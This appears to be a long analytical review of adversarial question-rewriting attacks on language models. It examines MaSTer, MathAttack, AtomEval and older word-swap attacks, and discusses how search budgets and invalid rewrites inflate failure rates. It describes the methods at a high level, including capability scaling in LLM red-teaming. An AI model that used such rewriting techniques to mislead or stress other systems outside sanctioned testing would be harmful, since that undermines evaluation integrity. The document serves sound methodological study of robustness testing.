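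|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 26 | 20 | 6 | 23% | 11–42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 24 | 12 | 12 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 6 | 9 | 60% | 36–80% |

The failure rate again falls as original accuracy rises, and ranking the models by their drop in accuracy again gives a different order. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B has the largest drop, 40 points, while Qwen3-32B has the highest failure rate. The 8B model solved more of the original problems than the 32B model, so parameter count would have been a poor measure of the target's strength here.

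The evidence for the trend is weak. Qwen3-32B failed on 9 of 15 problems, so one more failure would raise its rate by almost 7 percentage points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking failed on 6 of 26. If the two models were equally fragile, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time, and this is the most extreme of three possible comparisons. Hou and colleagues conclude that superior reasoning ability doesn't guarantee robustness. That conclusion requires only some genuine failures by the strongest model, but it had just six, so a few flawed rewrites among them would weaken the case for it.

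### Rewrites that also defeat other models

Hou and colleagues also tested whether GSM8K rewrites that had caused one model to fail would do the same to three others. The table shows how often each receiving model answered the rewrites incorrectly, and the last row gives its error rate on the original questions.

| Rewrites that defeated | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | LLaMA-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
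|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | – | 31.56 | 21.63 | 17.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.09 | – | 33.62 | 27.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.42 | 59.30 | – | 41.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 72.97 | 61.62 | 40.00 | – |
| Original questions | 54.74 | 36.85 | 23.58 | 16.91 |

Rewrites that defeated the DeepSeek model also defeated LLaMA-3.2-1B 72.97% of the time, while only 17.73% transferred in the other direction. Hou and colleagues suggest that attacks on stronger models expose more fundamental barriers.

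A simpler cause of much of the asymmetry is that the percentages seem to include questions that the receiving model would have got wrong anyway, since they correspond to 135 of the DeepSeek model's 185 failures and 50 of LLaMA-3.2-1B's 282. LLaMA-3.2-1B gets 54.74% of the original questions wrong, so the DeepSeek model's rewrites raise its error rate by only about 18 points. Rewrites that defeated LLaMA-3-8B raise the DeepSeek model's error rate by about 25 points, while those that defeated the DeepSeek model raise LLaMA-3-8B's by about 16. These increases are approximate because the questions that one model solves are not a random sample for another.

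Rewrites that defeated LLaMA-3.2-1B seem to be weak, since they barely raise any other model's errors above the ordinary rate. The search procedure can explain this because it stops at the first apparent success, which took an average of 4.4 queries for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 11.6 for the DeepSeek model. Mild rewrites are often enough to defeat a weak target but fail against a stronger one, so the rewrites that defeat the stronger target are more severe.

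Zhou, Wang and colleagues reported the asymmetry earlier, in *MathAttack* (2024). Their method leaves names, numbers, times and places unchanged and replaces other words with synonyms until the target fails. They checked every rewrite by hand and measured transfer only on questions that the receiving model had originally solved, which removed most of the problem with ordinary errors. Rewrites that defeated ChatGPT also defeated two small Google models, Flan-T5-large and Flan-T5-xl, 94.44% and 89.47% of the time. Rewrites that defeated those two models defeated ChatGPT 6.25% and 6.67% of the time.

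The effect is large, but the samples may be small. These percentages could come from as few as 17 of 18 and 17 of 19 cases, and from 1 of 16 and 1 of 15. Flan-T5-large also failed under 87.50% of the attacks aimed at it directly, so almost any rewrite that changed enough words might have made it fail.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with and without four worked examples before each problem, so differences in training can't explain the results. The examples raised its accuracy on simple GSM8K problems only from 84.69% to 88.27%, but cut the failure rate from 41.15% to 19.93%. Rewrites that made ChatGPT fail with the examples also made it fail without them 45.24% of the time, while those that made it fail without the examples also made it fail with them 20.56% of the time.

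Models can fail on the same rewritten question for different reasons. In one example from Hou and colleagues, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, for a total of $64. The rewrite adds a $10 vase and an instruction to ignore its cost. Only LLaMA-3-8B makes a mistake involving the vase, adding its cost after reaching $64. Gemma-2-2B leaves out the discount and answers $80. The DeepSeek model misreads the discount, which was already in the original question, as making each glass cost 60% of the one before, and gets about $12.50. LLaMA-3.2-1B subtracts the cost of the discounted glasses from the full price and gets $56.

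Transfer can't establish that a rewrite is fair, either, because several models would also fail a question with a faulty answer key or much harder arithmetic. A failure limited to one model is better evidence of fairness. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) tries to find such cases by rewriting MMLU questions so that a chosen target fails while other models keep their performance. If the other models still give the answer in the key, the question is probably still solvable.

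### Larger models that were less stable

The clearest evidence against a general benefit from size comes from robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that watch a robot attempt a task and score its progress from 1 to 5. They kept each recording the same and paraphrased the goal description. Their main measure is the share of recordings that a model scores as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another.

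Averaged over three kinds of paraphrase, this share rose from 16% for Gemma 3 12B to 26% for Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen3-VL family, it was 15% at 4B, 20% at 8B, 16% at 32B and 23% at 235B. Jeung and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't improve robustness to paraphrase and can reduce it. The Gemma result is fairly strong, but the Qwen trend is uneven, and in Llama 4 the share fell from 50% for Scout to 32% for the larger Maverick. The published rates are also consistent with samples of only 118 to 167 recordings per kind of paraphrase, so differences of a few points may be noise.

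This test could favor weak models, because a model can avoid contradictions by giving similar scores to every input, even if those scores are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable general-purpose model, but its scores were off by about one point on average. MaSTer, by contrast, counts only questions the target first answered correctly, so a target can't look robust by being consistently wrong.

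Skill at the particular task seems to matter more than size. Two models of 4B and 8B parameters, trained to score robot recordings, contradicted themselves on only 6% and 8% of recordings and were also the most accurate. On GSM8K, too, the failure rate follows the target's ability at arithmetic more closely than its size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, had a lower failure rate than the slightly larger LLaMA-3-8B.

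### Whether the gap between rewriter and target matters most

An attack's success might depend mainly on how much more capable the rewriter is than the target. In safety testing, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied over 600 attacker-target pairs (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025). They found that success rose with attacker capability and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

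For question rewriting, the idea can be made precise. Let R be the rewriter's capability and T the target's, measured on the same scale, and suppose the failure rate rises with

a × R − b × T

If only the gap matters, a equals b, and improving the attacker and the target by the same amount leaves the failure rate unchanged. Testing this requires attacker-target pairs with the same gap at different levels of capability. Varying only the target isn't enough, because a stronger target both raises T and narrows the gap. The AIME results therefore fit either explanation.

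Changing the target has affected the failure rate much more than changing the rewriter. With Qwen2.5-32B as the rewriter, the rate ranged from 94.00 to 22.00 across the eight GSM8K targets. Switching the rewriter to GPT-4o raised the rate by an average of 6.3 points on the three larger targets. This doesn't show that b is larger than a, because the targets ranged from 1B to 72B parameters and probably differed far more in capability than the two rewriters did.

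Yu and colleagues' results count against a strict version of the gap hypothesis. Their specially trained 3B rewriter is far less capable overall than DeepSeek-R1, yet five paraphrases were enough to make DeepSeek-R1 fail half of the SimpleQuestions items it had answered correctly. A rewriter can word a question confusingly without being able to answer it, and in MaSTer it is given the answer. GPT-5's much lower failure rate could reflect a wider gap or a more robust target.

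General capability is an imperfect guide to attacking skill in another setting too. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested models as referees of a role-playing game, using misleading scenarios written by other models. Scenarios by Gemini models caused errors 17.00% of the time on average, compared with 2.11% for those by GPT models, and the gap held for every target model. GPT-5.4, the most capable GPT model among the writers, produced weaker attacks than Claude. Even neutral versions of Gemini's scenarios led to errors 6.71% of the time, compared with 0.34% for GPT's, so part of Gemini's apparent strength as an attacker came from writing harder cases.

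## How repeated search picks up chance errors and flawed questions

MaSTer makes up to 15 attempts at each question and stops at the first counted failure. Each extra attempt raises the chance of finding a real weakness, but also the chance that the target makes a random error or that a flawed rewrite passes the verifier.

### One error in fifteen tries

Suppose a target makes a random mistake on a share e of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in M attempts is

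1 − (1 − e)^M

With e = 0.02 and M = 15, this probability is 1 − 0.98^15 = 0.26. A target that is right 98% of the time would fail 26% of the questions even if rewriting made them no harder. The three larger models that Qwen2.5-32B attacked on GSM8K had failure rates of 22% to 27%, so random errors at this rate could in principle account for all of their failures.

Chance errors probably account for much less, because they cluster on particular questions. If the 2% average came from a tenth of the questions, each with a 20% chance of an error per attempt, 15 attempts would produce at least one error on just under 10% of all questions.

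Recent results show that models' errors cluster strongly in certain question families. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers correctly in all 16 tries, four for each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have failed 30% of families, but it failed 7.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on 8.8% of single tries and failed 37% of families, compared with the 77% expected if its errors were independent.

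Even so, small error rates grow considerably under this rule. The two models are 6.6 points apart on single tries and 29.4 points apart when all 16 tries must succeed. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and the rest from questions it got right on only some runs.

In MaSTer's main experiments, the target runs at temperature 0, so repeating a question with the same wording would nearly always give the same answer. Chance errors come from changes in wording instead. When the target is almost equally likely to answer correctly or incorrectly, almost any rephrasing can change its answer, and each of 15 rewrites is another chance for an error.

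### What a larger budget does

Hou and colleagues varied the number of attempts on GSM8K. Increasing it from 15 to 50 (10 streams of 5 rounds) raised the failure rate from 78.33% to 97.00% for Gemma-2-2B and from 64.00% to 88.00% for LLaMA-3-8B. They report an average gain of 11.50 points, but their main results imply 21.3. Most of the gain came from the first five streams and the first three or four rounds.

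The paper presents the increase as a sign of the method's potential and adds that more robust targets need a larger budget for satisfactory results. But the targets were the same in both settings. LLaMA-3-8B looks more fragile than Gemma-2-2B if it faces 50 attempts and Gemma-2-2B faces 15, but less fragile if both face the same number. A failure rate means little without the budget, and the rates of all small models approach 100% as the budget grows.

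The rise does give some information about the questions. If each attempt had the same chance of success on every question, a success rate of 64% after 15 attempts would become 97% after 50. The rate for LLaMA-3-8B reached only 88%, so some of its correct answers seem to be harder to change than others.

Unequal budgets have also been a problem in other kinds of adversarial testing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some attacks rely on internal restarts or repeated queries, which can give them an unfair advantage when time or resources are unlimited. It also describes plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change instead of reporting a single success rate. For question rewriting, a plot of failure rate against number of attempts would serve the same purpose.

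Large search budgets also have advantages. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that score texts, for example by how well a passage answers a search query. Their search tries 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, and they found that smaller budgets could make a model look misleadingly robust. When an attack always succeeds, they can still compare models by the number of steps it took. One attack defeated a search model every time both before and after protective training, but the training raised the average number of steps from 16.2 to 24.3.

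A long search is safer when the attacker edits an irrelevant passage to make it rank first, because success is easy to check from the ranking. MaSTer relies on a language model to judge whether a rewritten problem still has the same answer, so a longer search also gives the model more chances to judge wrongly.

### Repeating the original question

Hou and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of many tries. They gave the target the original question as many times as MaSTer would have queried it, and counted a failure if any answer was wrong. The last two columns below convert each failure rate F, expressed as a fraction, into a failure probability per attempt, using 1 − (1 − F)^(1/15). The conversion assumes 15 independent attempts at every question, so the comparison is only rough.

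| Target and benchmark | Original question repeated | MaSTer | Per attempt, repeated | Per attempt, MaSTer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.00 | 94.00 | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GSM8K | 39.33 | 61.67 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.05 | 88.59 | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, MATH-500 | 42.02 | 62.74 | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the attack, not repetition, is the main cause of the failures. The rewrites clearly add some failures, since the MaSTer rate is higher than the rate with repetition alone in all four rows. But repetition alone produces 64% to 88% as many failures as the full attack, so it is hard to call it a minor factor.

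The two arms appear to have run at different temperatures. The paper gives a temperature of 0.6 for all the experiments in this part, but it labels the MaSTer figures as the original results, and they are identical to those of the main experiments, where the target ran at temperature 0. The control therefore includes random variation that the MaSTer arm lacked. Repeating the question at temperature 0 would have produced almost no failures, and a MaSTer run at 0.6 would probably have produced more than the table shows, so the gap at a common temperature could be wider than the reported one.

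The same problem affects the comparison with GSM-Plus at equal numbers of attempts. GSM-Plus had higher failure rates, but those rates also come from a retest at 0.6, while the MaSTer figures are again the original ones. Part of the difference may be sampling noise.

Even with matched temperatures, the control would only repeat each question, so it couldn't show the effect of harmless rewording. Measuring that effect would require another arm with 15 neutral rewrites per question, the target at temperature 0, and the same stopping rule. This arm would probably find many failures, because neutral paraphrases often changed the results of the Qwen3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested. If neutral rewrites produced most of MaSTer's failures, a rewriter's skill at attacking would matter much less than the number of versions it wrote.

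### Retesting the rewrites that succeeded

Hou and colleagues also ran each target five more times, at temperature 0.6, on every rewrite that had defeated it. LLaMA-3.2-1B now solved 47.13% of these rewrites on GSM8K and 41.04% on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B solved 54.40% and 46.46%.

In their view, the targets still fail often enough for these to be reproducible weaknesses. The control partly supports this. If the per-attempt estimates are roughly right, the same targets at the same temperature get the original GSM8K questions wrong only 3% to 7% of the time, compared with about half the time for the successful rewrites. But that comparison is biased in favor of the rewrites, because the search selected them after a target had already failed on them once, and the originals weren't selected that way. It would be fairer to take the original questions that a target got wrong during repeated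 sampling and retest those five times too.

The results also fit a less alarming interpretation, in which the target solves many of the rewrites counted as failures about half the time. Such a target can still solve the problem, and the test happened to record a wrong attempt. When a target often reaches the answer in the key, the rewrite is probably answerable and the key is probably still correct.

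Average accuracy doesn't show how many rewrites are like this. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the target solves every rewrite half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Reporting how many rewrites the target failed zero times, once, and so on up to five times in the retests would distinguish these cases without new runs.

The retests do allow a more sober version of the headline figures. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of retests that failed gives the expected failure rate if the target answers each successful rewrite once more:

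- LLaMA-3.2-1B on GSM8K: 94.00 × (1 − 0.4713) = 49.7
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on GSM8K: 61.67 × (1 − 0.5440) = 28.1

Both figures are about half the original ones but still high, because each comes from the worst wording the search could find. They are measured at a temperature of 0.6, so they are estimates for a target that samples its answers, which is how people usually run these models.

### Why sturdier targets give dirtier evidence

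Retests can expose chance errors, but a rewrite with the wrong answer in the key will keep counting as a failure. How much these flawed rewrites affect the results depends on how often the target fails valid ones.

Take all the rewrites that pass the verifier, and let v be the share of them that are valid. Let f be the target's failure rate on valid rewrites and g its rate of counted failures on invalid ones. The measured failure rate per rewrite is

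F = v × f + (1 − v) × g

and the share of counted failures that come from flawed rewrites is

(1 − v) × g / F

Normally g is high. If a rewrite has changed the correct answer, a target that solves the new problem correctly will give an answer that doesn't match the old key. If the verifier had accepted the pizza problem with no whole-number answer, almost anything the target wrote would have counted as a failure. A better target may have a higher g, because it finds the new correct answer more reliably.

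The table shows the flawed share of failures with g = 0.9.

| Failure rate on valid rewrites (f) | Flawed share, 95% of rewrites valid | Flawed share, 99% of rewrites valid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 20% | 19% | 4% |
| 10% | 32% | 8% |
| 5% | 49% | 15% |
| 2% | 70% | 31% |

Down each column, the rewriter and verifier stay the same while the target gets stronger, and a larger share of the target's failures are flawed. In the middle column, that share rises from about one in eleven for the weakest target to more than half for the strongest.

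An audit of one target's failures therefore doesn't show what share of another target's failures are flawed. Suppose an audit of a target with f = 0.5 finds that 2% of its failures are flawed. With the same rewriter and verifier, the flawed share for a target with f = 0.02 would be about 34%. Auditors have to sample failures from the most robust target in a comparison, because the flawed share is highest there.

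Repeated search makes the absolute rates much higher. If 5% of rewrites are invalid, 15 independent attempts will include at least one invalid rewrite for 54% of questions. With v = 0.95, g = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the measured failure rate is 6.4% with one rewrite per question and 63% with 15. If only failures on valid rewrites counted, the rate with 15 attempts would be 25%.

More attempts can also raise the share of failures that are flawed. Suppose a tenth of the questions have a real weak spot, where the target fails 20% of valid rewrites, and the target never fails a valid rewrite of the others. The average f is still 2%, and the flawed share is 70% with one attempt per question, 85% with 15, and 91% with 50. The share rises because the search quickly finds the real weak spots and stops, while on the other questions it continues until a flawed rewrite passes the verifier or the budget runs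 out.

These rates are made up, and measured rates vary a great deal between rewriters and tasks. But a recent audit of physics benchmarks found shares of flawed questions as high as any in the table, without any rewriting. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong on every attempt, according to the benchmark's own scoring. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, had 98 such questions. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in only 8.

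Real errors made up an even smaller share in the three benchmarks that drew on existing exercises. Of 152 questions marked wrong on every attempt, 57 had faults in the question or the answer and 91 had faults in the grading, which left 4 real errors. Many of the grading faults came from programs that failed to recognize a correct formula in an equivalent form. MaSTer uses a language model to compare the answers, which should avoid most such faults.

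*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) had already found the pattern on easier material. On most of the older benchmarks it cleaned up, more than half of model errors came from wrong labels or bad questions, although the share ranged from 0% to 93%. Almost every model still made some real mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

The physics audit included only questions that the model failed on every attempt. This rule removes most chance errors but few flawed questions, so the flawed share goes up. The same would happen if MaSTer kept only the failures that recur on retest. Suppose 2% of the successful rewrites are flawed and fail 90% of retests, while the others fail half of theirs. Among the rewrites that fail five retests out of five, 28% would be flawed. Real weaknesses that recur every time would lower that figure, but researchers can't distinguish a real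 weakness from a wrong answer key by reproducibility alone.

Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem while building their benchmark of easy questions. They kept a question only if at least one model from a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then kept only the families (a main question and its variants) whose main question at least three of four people could solve, which left 251. A further audit removed 115 of these, or 46%, for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task, or problems with automatic grading. Nobody audited a comparable set selected without models, so it is unclear how much of the 46% is due to the selection. The audit does show that four people can answer a question without anyone noticing what is wrong with it or its variants.

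### Earlier evidence from questions chosen to defeat a model

Researchers studied this kind of selection before language models were good enough to rewrite questions. Those older papers use "adversary" for the model that the questions have to defeat, which in MaSTer's terms is the target, not the rewriter.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used an algorithm called AFLite to remove the easy questions from four existing datasets, leaving the remaining questions unchanged. An adversary model turns each question into a list of numbers, and AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of that data. It discards the questions that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 adversary models and tested all 18 on each of the resulting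 sets.

Nearly every model scored lower against stronger adversaries, though the weakest models tended slightly the other way. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, where guessing among the three labels gives about 33%. Filtering did not change the questions themselves, so selection caused the whole drop.

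The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. With the strongest adversaries, all the scores on MNLI and on a similar dataset were close together, so a handful of questions could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues suggest that some instability is expected when most of the remaining questions are hard for every model. That is a reasonable defense of the algorithm, but it doesn't help someone using the filtered set to choose a model.

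A model received an extra penalty when the adversary was built on the same pretrained model. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when this was the case, and none rose. Every MaSTer score includes a penalty of this kind, because the search selects questions for each target that the same target got wrong. The rule is the same for all targets, but the accuracy after the attack isn't an estimate of how the target would do on difficult wordings in general.

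Two of the datasets had five people's labels for each question, so Phang and colleagues could check how much annotators agreed on the questions that survived the filter. The stronger the adversary, the less the annotators agreed. Agreement was high on the questions that the algorithm discarded in its first round, whichever adversary it used. Low agreement may mean that a question is hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the data don't show which. All three would lower a strong model's score, but only difficulty would be a fair reason.

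They also looked at ANLI, a dataset in which people wrote new questions to try to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. Most other models scored at about chance on the questions from those rounds, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A score below chance is a clear sign of selection, since random guessing would do better.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, ran the experiment closest to MaSTer's loop, with people in place of the rewriter. Paid workers read a passage and wrote questions about it until a model gave the wrong answer. Three separate runs used progressively stronger models: BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Three other people then tried to answer each question in the validation and test sets, and if none of them matched the writer's answer, Bartolo and colleagues discarded the question as unanswerable. They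 measured human performance on the remaining questions by the word overlap between one person's answer and the writer's.

| Model to beat | Writers' attempts that defeated it | Of these, unanswerable | Unanswerable, as a share of all attempts | Human score on the remaining test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 12.05% | 7.2% | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 47.1% | 14.59% | 6.9% | 76.9 |
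| RoBERTa-Large | 44.0% | 17.37% | 7.6% | 73.7 |

The fourth column, the product of the two before it, barely changes. Against each model, the writers produced an unanswerable question that counted as a win on about 7% of their attempts. Wins with answerable questions fell from 52% of attempts against BiDAF to 36% against RoBERTa-Large, so unanswerable questions made up a growing share of all wins. The formula predicts this when (1 − v) × g stays constant and f falls.

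The match is approximate, because the success rates and the answerability checks cover somewhat different sets of questions. The check also discards some valid questions that were merely too hard for the three people who tried them, as Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge. Human scores fell by almost five points even on the questions that passed, so the questions written against stronger models were also harder for people.

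Chance also affected these experiments. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of the collected questions with an exact match, but on the validation sets the retrained versions got 10.7% right for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT-Large and 15.7% for RoBERTa-Large. The original models had missed those questions because of chance differences in training. Bartolo and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by using several models at once as the adversary. Phang and colleagues considered the same remedy for filtering and warned that it would still select questions on which people disagree, since every adversary they tried had favored those.

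## Invalid rewrites, and why a weaker rewriter can look like the better attacker

Because a raw failure rate also counts spoiled questions, a clumsy rewriter can come out ahead of a careful one.

### How a rewrite becomes invalid

In the pizza problem from MaSTer, Marie has $17 left for boxes that cost $8.50 each, and the answer key is two. One small edit can make the problem invalid. The impossible version below comes from the run that Hou and colleagues print, and the other four are made up.

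| Fault | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | The price of the milk disappears | The money left for pizza is unknown |
| Changed fact | Marie pays $58.50 in total | The correct answer is three, but the key is still two |
| Ambiguity | The milk also comes in boxes, and the question asks how many boxes she bought | Two and seven are both reasonable answers |
| Impossible problem | Marie also buys two bottles of water and gets a $2 discount | The pizzas would have to cost $18, which is not the price of a whole number of boxes |
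| Key that no longer fits | The question asks how much the pizza cost | The correct answer is $17, but the key is still two |

If the verifier missed one of these faults, MaSTer would count any answer other than two as a failure, even a correct answer to the new problem. A target that pointed out the impossibility in the fourth row would also fail, though few models do this. When Golsefid deliberately gave arithmetic problems an impossible premise, three of the four models flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time, and the fourth 47%. The models mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number.

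Invalid rewrites don't always inflate the failure rate, because some faults make a question easier. A rewrite that gives away the final answer, for example, can hide a real weakness. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) audits rewrites for leaked answers, as well as for missing numbers, changed units, and dropped or added constraints.

*RePro* measured how often three earlier methods for rewriting mathematics benchmarks produced faulty problems. Wrong reference answers were the most common fault, affecting 5% to 13% of the rewrites on GSM8K and 13% to 20% on MATH, a harder set. At most 3.5% of rewrites were unclear or incomplete, and at most 6.4% had no acceptable solution. Some of these methods change the numbers and need a new reference answer, which gives them more chances to get it wrong than a method that keeps the original numbers. But one method meant to preserve the calculation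 still had wrong answers for 11% of its GSM8K rewrites and 19% of its MATH rewrites.

For two of the three methods, the share of correct answers also fell with problem difficulty, from around 90% on the two easiest levels of MATH to between 75% and 80% on the two hardest. Rewrites of competition problems may therefore need closer checking than rewrites of grade-school arithmetic, although they are also harder to check.

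Language models write invalid rewrites even when nobody asks them to cause failures. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a model wrote "harmless" paraphrases of the explanations that accompany answers. An audit found 36 of 50 strictly valid and 43 acceptable under a looser standard. Golsefid's automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 variants of GSM8K problems, or 21%. Some of the rejected variants may have been valid, because one check rejects variants that add too little text.

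### What earlier attacks lost when validity counted

Before language models wrote whole rewrites, many attacks replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, had preserved the original text's meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many human readers might also consider the altered review negative.

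Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler accept only closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and added a grammar checker. Its success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, a drop of 71 to 88 points. The stricter similarity limits caused nearly all of the drop. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 53–87%.

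Strict similarity limits also exclude some rewrites that people would accept, so the fall doesn't mean that over 70% of the original attacks were invalid. The remaining success rate probably understates what a careful attacker could achieve. On the three datasets where people rated the results, average scores for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18.

The same paper contains an early example of an attacker that looked stronger because its limits were looser. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler also allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and by 12.0% to 10.6% under stricter ones. The second gap is within sampling error, and GeneticAttack used more than 40 times as many queries in each case, so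 it is hard to say which search is better for a given number of queries.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, filtered the output of many attacks to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark covering five language-understanding tasks. For most attack methods, the filters rejected more than 85% of the successful examples. Automatic checks removed roughly 60% to 80% before anyone read them, because they did not fool other models or altered too many words. Human annotators then rejected about half or more of the rest, because the annotators disagreed with each other or their majority label differed from the original. This breakdown is milder than the abstract's claim that around 90% of examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

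Filtering also changed which attack looked best. On MNLI, T3, which manipulates sentence structure, had the highest raw success rate at 91.23%, compared with 69.35% for TextBugger, which inserts typos. After filtering, TextBugger's rate was 8.94% and T3's was 3.41%. People can usually understand a sentence with typos, whereas a rearranged sentence may no longer mean the same thing.

The largest human study in this early work found that attacks differ widely in validity. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about texts from nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the originals. The figure for individual attacks ranged from 55.4%, hardly better than guessing, to 87.5%.

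Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people gave 28.14% of the attacked texts a different label from the original. But participants also disagreed with the expected label for 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so only about 17 percentage points can be attributed to the attacks. The study covers film and service reviews, where a single adjective can reverse the label, and rates could be quite different for other tasks.

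### How AtomEval checks a rewritten claim

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues checked the validity of attacks by two language models of very different strength, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the small open model Mistral-7B. They used 400 false claims from FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence. The targets were two fact-checking models, one built on BERT and the other on Google's Gemma-7B, that decide whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim.

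The rewriter receives the claim and the evidence and writes one new version, which should fool the fact-checker while still making the same false claim. It does this in five styles:

- AdvAdd adds a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't contain.
- Colloquial rewriting changes the vocabulary and tone.
- DeSePtion, named after an earlier attack, makes the claim more roundabout.
- FactMix blends the claim with facts from the evidence.
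- Omission leaves information out.

The check breaks the original claim into its smallest verifiable facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and sometimes a modifier such as a date. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then tests whether the rewrite implies each fact. Extra rules compare dates, months, quantities and words that express exclusivity. A rewrite passes only if it preserves every part of the original claim.

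The validity-aware success rate is then

claims whose rewrite fools the fact-checker and passes the check / claims the fact-checker originally judged correctly

This is the valid failure rate with an attempt budget of one. The raw success rate has the same denominator but leaves out the check.

One claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The evidence gives the year as 2007, so the correct label is "refuted". A valid rewrite must keep both the American nationality and the 2010 date. GPT-4.1 wrote that insider reports had revealed the film to be an American production made in 2010, which is valid. Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders believed the film dated from 2005, so its rewrite is invalid. A fact-checker that accepts the 2007 date as supported is correct, but the raw success rate counts this as a successful attack.

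A strict reader could also object to the GPT-4.1 version, because it asserts the false date less directly than the original does. It describes what reports have revealed, and such a sentence could be true even if the reports are wrong.

The check tests only whether the original claim follows from the rewrite, so the rewrite can add details. This is logically sound for false claims, because a statement that implies something false must itself be false. Of GPT-4.1's 171 valid successes in the DeSePtion style against BERT, 123 added some detail that the evidence doesn't support, but the correct label was still "refuted".

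A one-way check would not be enough for true claims or mathematics problems. Adding a detail without evidence can make a true claim unsupported, and the impossible pizza problem keeps everything in the original but adds the water and the discount. A verifier for rewritten questions therefore has to check for harmful additions as well as losses.

### Raw and valid success side by side

*AtomEval* reports how many times each attack succeeded and how many of those successes passed the check. The rates imply that BERT originally judged 331 of the 400 claims correctly and Gemma 375. The table gives the percentage of those claims on which each attack succeeded.

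| Target and style | GPT-4.1, raw | Mistral-7B, raw | GPT-4.1, valid | Mistral-7B, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AdvAdd | 11.18 | 38.97 | 11.18 | 12.69 |
| BERT, colloquial | 12.69 | 25.68 | 10.27 | 9.67 |
| BERT, DeSePtion | 57.10 | 90.03 | 51.66 | 15.11 |
| BERT, FactMix | 31.12 | 58.61 | 13.29 | 14.20 |
| BERT, omission | 25.08 | 49.85 | 1.51 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, AdvAdd | 2.93 | 41.87 | 2.93 | 6.67 |
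| Gemma, colloquial | 17.07 | 40.53 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| Gemma, DeSePtion | 8.00 | 68.27 | 7.47 | 8.80 |
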